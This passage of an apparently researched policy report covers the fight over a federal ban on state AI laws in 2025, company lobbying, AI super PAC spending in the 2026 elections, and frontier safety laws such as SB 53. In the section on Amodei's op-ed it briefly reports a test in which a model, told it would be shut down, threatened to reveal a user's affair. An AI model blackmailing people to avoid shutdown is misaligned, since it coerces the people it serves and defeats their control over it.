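| Safety rules for frontier models, such as New York's RAISE Act | Stopped for ten years | Stopped for five years |
| Disclosure of training data and labels on AI content | Stopped for ten years | Stopped for five years |
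| Rules on AI in hiring, lending and rent-setting | Stopped for ten years | Stopped for five years |
| Protection of artists' voices and likenesses | Possibly stopped | Exempt if the burden on AI was not undue or disproportionate |
| Children's online safety | Stopped where the law singled out AI | Exempt if the burden on AI was not undue or disproportionate |
| General consumer protection and civil rights law | Exempt | Exempt, but possibly subject to the burden test |

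Frontier developers lost little in the compromise. It softened the ban for state laws on the subjects that worried parents and musicians, but kept it for laws about catastrophic risk.

### What each company did

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the companies had largely let trade associations speak for them. These included the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a technology and telecommunications group.

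Andreessen Horowitz came closest to a public endorsement. On June 25, Marc Andreessen shared posts on X that argued for the provision, and Bloomberg Government called the ban a top priority for his firm. The next day, the venture capital industry's association, NVCA (2025), wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune to express "strong support for the 10-year moratorium." A lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told the newsletter Obsolete that the provision came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it too but feared looking greedy. But a political consultant advising opponents told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by technology companies already facing state bills. Both sources spoke anonymously and worked against the measure, so it remains unclear who started it.

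The firm later distanced itself somewhat from the provision. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that people had wrongly understood the provision to prohibit all state law for ten years, and that he was not sure the firm would "completely agree with that policy stance." He was right that the provision exempted general laws, but it still covered much more than the rules on model development that his firm wanted the federal government to control.

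Commenting on the fight over the proposed ban on state AI laws, Microsoft's chief lobbyist, Fred Humphries, told Bloomberg that the country could not have "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security." His published remark does not mention the ten-year ban itself. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's position had changed greatly since its 2023 licensing plan, although that plan also gave states no role.

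Meta said little in its own name and relied on others. American Edge, a lobbying group to which Meta has given tens of millions of dollars, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium. That spring, Meta had also asked the administration to preempt state laws that conflicted with its "pro-innovation agenda," as quoted in Obsolete.

The *Financial Times* reported on June 18 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban. This report is the main evidence that Google and Amazon sought the ban, but it is limited. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* says the report relied on unnamed sources and on the work of Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade group INCOMPAS and lobbied for the proposal on its members' behalf. The four companies declined to comment, according to AppleInsider.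 Much of what the sources described may have been Pickering's lobbying rather than separate campaigns by the four companies.

Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying from April through June, Amazon $4.5 million and Google $3.2 million, according to Axios (2025). These totals also cover taxes, online advertising, satellites and other issues, and the lobbying disclosures do not show how much was spent on the moratorium.

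OpenAI argued openly for preemption without clearly endorsing this version of it. Chris Lehane posted in support of preemption on LinkedIn in the last week of June. At a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork*, Altman said a patchwork of state rules "would probably be a real mess." He still thought powerful systems would need guardrails, preferably narrow ones that could change with the technology, but he worried that rules that took several years to write would be out of date before they were finished. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* describes OpenAI as lobbying publicly for a moratorium, citing SB 1047. OpenAI's much narrower request in March had used the same example.

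| Company | Public endorsement | Reported lobbying for the ban | Support through other groups | General support for federal rules | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, through Andreessen's posts | Yes, as a top priority | Not needed to establish its position | Yes, for model development | No |
| Microsoft | Nearly: an executive attacked differing state laws during the fight | Yes, as a top priority | INCOMPAS | Yes | Declined to comment on its lobbying |
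| Meta | None reported | Yes, as a top priority | INCOMPAS, TechNet and American Edge | Yes | Mostly silent in its own name |
| Google | None reported | Yes, from unnamed sources | INCOMPAS and TechNet | Yes, for frontier models | Mostly silent |
| Amazon | None reported | Yes, from unnamed sources | INCOMPAS and TechNet | Complained of a patchwork but did not ask for preemption | Mostly silent |
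| OpenAI | Of preemption, but not clearly of this text | Not among the companies in the *Financial Times* report | TechNet | Yes | No |

Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, yet its chief executive was the moratorium's most prominent critic in the industry, so the TechNet entries alone are weak evidence of a member company's position.

### Amodei's case against the moratorium

Amodei published his objections in *The New York Times* on June 5. He began with a test of Anthropic's newest model, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In the test, the model had access to a user's emails, learned that the user planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal an affair unless the user dropped the plan.

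His main argument was that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year ban (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." On that forecast, the ban would prevent the states from acting throughout the period in which they might need to. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument." He argued that with a moratorium and no federal plan, neither the states nor Washington would be able to respond.

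Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily, but he worried that they might stop as the commercial stakes grew. The standard could supersede state laws once Congress adopted it, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*.

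Amodei objected to preempting state laws without a federal law to replace them, but he was willing to give them up in exchange for a fairly light one. In 2023 he had asked Congress to keep new models off the market until they passed safety tests, but a company could satisfy the 2025 proposal with weak testing as long as it published an honest account of it.

Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* suggested that Anthropic was acting out of self-interest and predicted that it would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Anthropic could have met the standard easily, since it already did most of what it required. But a duty to publish test results does not keep anyone off the market, and Amodei aimed it at developers of the most powerful models, few of whom are small start-ups. The criticism would have fit his 2023 proposal better.

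### The coalition against it

The moratorium's opponents agreed on little except their opposition to it. According to Inside Privacy, they included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors.

State officials were defending their own powers and, in many cases, laws they had just passed. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* quotes the attorneys general calling the ban "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms." They were thinking of deepfakes, phone scams and rent-setting software. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida pointed to child-safety rules he had signed.

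Parents' groups opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says drove her 14-year-old son to suicide, wrote to lawmakers that it would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity." More than 130 organizations working on child safety and consumer protection then opposed the Blackburn-Cruz text too. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements that Cantwell's side published, they warned that the burden test would endanger the laws that the amendment was supposed to spare. The music industry had its own interest in preserving the ELVIS Act. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the amendment.

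Catastrophic risk played a smaller part in the opposition. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the ban, and Amodei's essay was partly about dangerous capabilities, but most opponents were protecting laws on other subjects. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, later cited both AI risk and states' rights, saying she would not support "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines" by taking rights away from the states.

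Populist Republicans mattered because the margins were small. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed, four Republican senators were enough to remove the provision. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking Thune to drop it, and Rick Scott and Ron Johnson had expressed doubts. The bill also had to return to the House, where it had passed by one vote and Greene was threatening to switch sides if the ban survived.

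Reconciliation meant the moratorium's supporters did not need Democratic votes, but it also removed any chance of winning some. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had helped defeat SB 1047 in 2024, but few Democrats would defend a provision in Trump's signature bill, whatever they thought of state AI laws. The consultant who spoke to Obsolete believed the fight had made opposing New York's RAISE Act politically toxic for national Democrats as well.

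### The vote of July 1

The compromise lasted about a day. On Monday evening, June 30, Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to delete the whole provision. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." On the Senate floor, she listed bills on privacy and deepfakes that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had passed such laws.

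The Senate voted on the moratorium during an overnight session that covered dozens of amendments. Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, and the vote opened five minutes later (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). At 4:24 the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment, which removed the moratorium, by 99 votes to 1. The only vote against it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill and had just announced that he would not seek reelection. The Senate passed the bill later that day, and Trump signed it on July 4.

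Not all of the 99 senators who voted to strike the provision opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike it, but Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that he still defended the compromise that night. He said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Cruz had an obvious reason to say so, but one of his opponents, Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived."

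Once Blackburn and a few other Republicans had joined the Democrats, supporters of the moratorium could not win. Voting to keep it would have achieved nothing and given future opponents material for campaign ads. Removing it also helped the rest of the bill, because some conservatives had been reluctant to vote for the bill with the AI provision in it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The bill passed the Senate only when Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie, so losing one more Republican vote over a side issue would have defeated it. Support for the compromise and opposition to it probably differed by only a few votes.

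Some of the moratorium's leading opponents also accepted preemption in principle. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed federal legislation that overrode them, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Cantwell wanted a national framework for AI. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that had fought the ban, told StateScoop that he might have supported preemption if it came with a good federal standard. These positions were close to Amodei's. The vote is much stronger evidence that senators would not defend a ban with no replacement than that they wanted to keep state laws permanently.

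Efforts to preempt state AI laws soon resumed. Representative Brett Guthrie, whose committee had written the original ban, promised after the vote that "we're still gonna work it." Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. In June 2026, Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would freeze many state laws for three years and impose federal duties on frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said of the defeat that the industry "was just not organized well enough" and needed political tools for the next attempt.

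## AI super PACs, from August 2025 to the 2026 midterm elections

In late August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, a group of investors and technology executives announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules, and its nonprofit arm has received $40 million from Anthropic.

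AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future spent the most on a House primary in New York and a Senate race in South Carolina. The candidate it opposed in New York lost, but the winner had supported the same AI safety law. The candidate it supported in South Carolina also lost.

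### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter of California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Piper (2026) explains in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that politicians who opposed crypto could expect expensive ads against them, and that the defeats probably made many others reluctant to propose rules. She thinks the strategy worked because most voters were not paying attention to crypto, so politicians lost little by leaving the industry alone.

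The two networks share donors and staff. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, is a spokesman for Fairshake and runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist.

Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes much of it to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third affiliate, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers in October 2026. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, as campaigning for federal instead of state regulation. WYSU (2026) reported that the network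 has also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

The network had good reason to court both parties, since an ordinary preemption bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. It promised to support candidates of either party who were committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI." NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, called this phrase a euphemism for blocking state AI laws. Vlasto and Moffatt did complain of a "patchwork of regulation" at the launch, but "national regulatory framework" doesn't specify what the federal government would require, so candidates could qualify whether they supported strict federal audits or almost no federal rules.

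*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the television and digital ads of both Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk who was running for a House seat in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the primary, but the result is hardly evidence of what Texas Republicans think about state AI laws.

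### Announced money and reported money

Leading the Future has announced far more funding than its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed. In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network cited "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed." In January 2026, it said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. But the filings released on January 30 showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

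| Date | Leading the Future's announcement | Federal filings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million committed | $25 million received that month |
| January 2026 | $125 million raised, $70 million on hand | $50.8 million raised, $49.6 million on hand |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million raised | Another $25 million raised in the first quarter |

This is partly because the announcements covered more organizations. NOTUS reported that the $125 million included nonprofit advocacy groups, which don't have to name their donors. Such a group can run ads praising or attacking a candidate's record on AI and, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for," only has to report its total income to the tax authorities once a year. The public therefore can't check how much Build American AI has raised or from whom.

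The launch money probably also included pledges. PYMNTS described it as $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. By the end of 2025, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had paid $25 million between them, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had paid another $25 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a further $25 million in February 2026.

Judging by its own figures, the network also seems to have counted money it had not yet received. If it had collected $125 million and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million in about four months, but the super PACs' cash balances were little more than $1 million below their receipts. Build American AI could have spent the rest, but that would be a lot for a group that had announced its first "multimillion-dollar" ad campaign only in October. Nonprofits may well have held the roughly $20 million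 by which the network's cash figure exceeded the super PACs' balances.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a database run by the writer Molly White, puts the total in the network's filings for the election cycle at $80.8 million. That figure appears to count a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big twice. Without the double counting, the total given to the network's super PACs by outside donors is about $76 million, roughly half of what the network had announced by April.

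### Brockman's gifts and OpenAI

Four people gave $75 million of that disclosed $76 million, although the launch announcement described Leading the Future as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators." The investors Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, a couple, gave $12.5 million each.

These were all personal gifts, but the donors' companies treated them differently. The announcement named Andreessen Horowitz as a supporter, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, wrote that the firm aimed to use Leading the Future to support politicians who understood the promise of AI.

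OpenAI distanced itself from the network in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, after employees had pressed Chris Lehane about the relationship at a meeting in May. The company said it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It described the Brockmans' support as personal and said it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations." It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

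The filings support the narrow claim that OpenAI gave no money to Leading the Future's super PACs, although White's database lists the Brockmans' $25 million under OpenAI. It is less clear whether the company was as detached from the network as it suggested. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lehane took part in early conversations about founding the network. OpenAI had also asked for preemption, Leading the Future's main goal, in its own name in March 2025.

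By the spring of 2026 the two had diverged somewhat. Build American AI supported the Illinois frontier safety bill in May but criticized its requirement for outside audits. OpenAI did not join the lobbying against that bill. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman's gifts are good evidence of what one of OpenAI's most senior leaders wanted, but they can't establish the company's position.

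### Meta's state super PACs

Meta committed $65 million of company money to four super PACs for state elections, its largest political effort to date, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Two of the PACs were new, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. They started in Texas, where Meta was building three AI data centers, and in Illinois, where they spent on at least four races for the state legislature. Meta said it would support state candidates "who embrace AI development" and defend American technology leadership.

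Congress had refused to stop states from enforcing AI laws, but Meta could still pursue the goal of preemption by helping elect state legislators who would not pass such laws. This strategy suits a large company better than a start-up because it requires political campaigns in many states at once.

In October 2026, weeks before the election, Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). The remaining $40 million was still more than Leading the Future's super PACs spent on federal races.

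Google also spent on state politics in its own name. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) calculated that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races. Some of that money surely concerned taxes, privacy and data centers as well as AI safety, but the donors were trying to influence the legislature that had passed both SB 1047 and SB 53.

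### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its structure is similar to Leading the Future's: Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a nonprofit, Public First Action, campaigns for AI safeguards.

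Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to groups that opposed AI safeguards. The policies it expected the nonprofit to support included transparency rules for frontier developers, tighter controls on chip exports, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards." That was close to Amodei's position during the moratorium fight.

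The press treated the gift as campaign money. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it as going to a group that was backing congressional candidates. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, it specified that neither donation could be used to influence an election. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's research and public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money in May to Public First's super PAC, which can use it for or against candidates.

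Public First's finances are no easier to check than Leading the Future's. At the end of June, the nonprofit announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). This figure was also self-reported, and the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Anthropic's first gift would account for a quarter of the total.

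The funding of the two networks leaves both companies' positions unclear. OpenAI's president personally financed a campaign for preemption that the company later disowned. Anthropic openly gave corporate money to a group that takes part in elections, but insisted that none of its money was used for electoral work.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target because of his AI record. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. He was running in a crowded primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Bores used the attacks in his campaign and told NOTUS that Leading the Future's backers wanted "unbridled control over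 the American workforce."

Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all of what Leading the Future's network spent opposing candidates in the 2026 cycle. Public First spent even more to support him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. Sataua put that share at about $15 million. Other groups also spent heavily, and outside spending in the race exceeded $40 million, more than in any other House primary of the cycle.

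Bores lost on June 23, finishing second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat would probably still go to a supporter of the law.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He said that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." He also thought the network didn't celebrate because it knew it had not caused the defeat. Asked about the result for Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Piper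 had reached a conclusion similar to Calvin's the day before the vote. She thought the Fairshake strategy failed because voters do care about AI.

Bores rose in the polls during the campaign, but it is hard to say how much the attacks contributed. A state legislator in a crowded field often starts with low poll numbers because few voters know the candidates. Public First also spent at least $13 million on advertising in his favor. Some of that support may have been a response to Leading the Future, since Public First's organizers credited their surge in donations to the backlash against such spending. If so, the attacks helped Bores indirectly by bringing in his allies, though they might still have lost him the few thousand votes he needed.

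The race's effect on other politicians matters more for preemption than who holds one seat. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI safety bill could conclude from the Bores race that it would bring $8 million in hostile ads, but also more than that in support. Nobody had offered Fairshake's targets support on this scale. Carson explicitly promised such support a week after the primary, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

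### Results in November 2026

Both networks spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although its network still had $34 million in the bank.

Sledge, citing people who follow campaign finance and the industry, says the super PACs were cautious because they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout." This fits the timing, but Leading the Future had another reason for caution. It wanted votes from both parties, and spending heavily in the races that would decide control of Congress would have antagonized one of them. Spending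 in primaries carries less of that risk, and in a safe district the primary winner usually wins the seat.

South Carolina was the main exception. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, by Sataua's count. Later filings bring the total to $5.2 million, some of it spent on her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

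The table gives the results of seven close races in which one or both networks spent money, counting spending in the primaries. It draws on Sataua and on White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The vote shares come from counts published the day after the election.

| Race | Spending by the networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
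| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
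| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races here, and Public First in two of its four. They opposed each other only in Florida, where Leading the Future's side won although the group spent less than a third as much as Public First. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

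These results are weak evidence of how AI money affected the races. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans. Flint and Buckhout might have lost without any AI money, and so might Singer and Marques, whom the pro-regulation network supported. The evidence of public hostility toward data centers is stronger. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In South Carolina, Andrews used that hostility against a candidate the industry was financing, though nobody can say how many votes it changed.

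### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. Suppose it spends $50,000 on each of 45 safe seats and $5 million on each of five close races. If it wins all the safe seats and loses all the close races, it can advertise a 90 percent win rate even though it spent more than 90 percent of its money on losing candidates.

Fairshake had a similar record in 2026. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Its biggest loss was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate despite the $64 million the crypto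 industry spent to stop him.

White found the same pattern among AI super PACs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *WIRED*'s account as Stan relayed it. Many of the candidates it backed won, but they would have won without the money. Combined totals for crypto and AI can also mislead. White counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side, but most of that money went to the Ohio race, which was about crypto.

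Spending on safe seats is still useful to a lobby. White describes it as a way to buy or reward loyalty, and a member's vote on a preemption bill counts the same whatever their margin of victory. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and nearly $1 million supporting Representative Joseph Morelle, both New York Democrats. If such members later help a federal framework pass the House or reach 60 votes in the Senate, the spending will have worked better than the November results suggest. Their voting records would be a better measure of its effect than the number of seats won, although some of them probably supported the industry before it spent anything on them.

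Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That was fair for South Carolina, but Bores, the candidate Public First had backed most heavily, had already lost, and two Republicans it supported lost in November. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

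## Company positions on state and federal rules, July 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat it as compliant with state safety rules if it had signed a European code or an agreement with a federal agency. A year later it asked California to make its safety law stricter, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, but was now willing to accept binding federal duties in return. Anthropic had taken a similar position in 2025 and endorsed California's law before the legislature passed it. The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are harder to establish.

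### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's second frontier safety bill, SB 53, was much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties cover the same large developers as the Illinois law. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft or tampering (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 does not require outside audits or forbid companies to release dangerous models.

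Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and requires the state to review it every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following the company's own framework. The framework calls for special safeguards on models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the accusation. If the group was right, the state could seek a fine, whereas before 2026 OpenAI would only have broken a promise.

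### OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's endorsement

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI proposed to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant with state AI safety rules once it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A safety agreement with a relevant federal agency would also count.

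OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, so it would have qualified immediately. Under the proposal, a company also complied simply by signing, whatever it did afterwards. If OpenAI had signed the code and then ignored its own safety framework, the European Union might have acted, but California could not have. The federal route required even less, because CAISI tests models by agreement and has no power to fine companies. Meta had refused to sign the European code that July, so it would have needed a federal agreement to benefit.

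Lehane argued that the European code already covered much of what California was considering, and that states could not carry out tests requiring national security expertise. The overlap is a good reason for California to accept a safety report written for European regulators, but a weaker reason for it to give up enforcement. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of "some subset of the 1,000" AI bills then in state legislatures. It used the bill count more carefully here than in March, when it cited "781 and counting."

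The final version of SB 53 adopted a small part of this idea. It allows California to let companies report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict and the company follows it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. The company still preferred federal regulation of frontier safety, but argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Congress. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, since it already published a safety framework and the bill had dropped the parts of SB 1047 that it had disliked most. But it made the endorsement before the final votes, when legislators could still have rejected the bill.

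OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against the bill. OpenAI's later posts list SB 53 among the state laws it has supported. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had followed the company's dealings over the bill, found that description "a little funny."

### New York's law and the White House

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed law while calling for federal legislation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all emphasizing transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

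In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He issued Executive Order 14365 in December. In March 2026 the administration published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development without creating a new federal AI regulator.

The order and the framework sought to preempt state AI laws, a goal that OpenAI, Google and TechNet had supported a year earlier. Anthropic's stated position conflicted with both, because the company wanted stronger federal safeguards before any preemption and the March framework offered few against catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not attack the order in its main policy posts that year, but in practice it worked against part of the policy by encouraging states to pass frontier safety laws while the administration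 had a task force for challenging state AI laws in court.

### OpenAI's blueprint and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI published its most detailed proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. It urged Congress to model a national law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit bill, which Governor Pritzker had not yet signed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the proposal came out the day after another White House order on frontier AI and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

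The company used the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states pass matching safety laws and Congress later adopts them as the national standard. Calvin thought it sounded "kinda like normal federalism." American states have often tried out policies before Congress took them up, but companies have less often urged states to copy one another so that Congress can then take over.

OpenAI proposed that federal law require frontier developers to assess and reduce severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect unreleased models from theft, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The largest developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Violators would face enforceable penalties, and liability law would contain no "blanket safe harbors." In March 2025, OpenAI had wanted companies to receive liability protection just for volunteering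 to work with the government.

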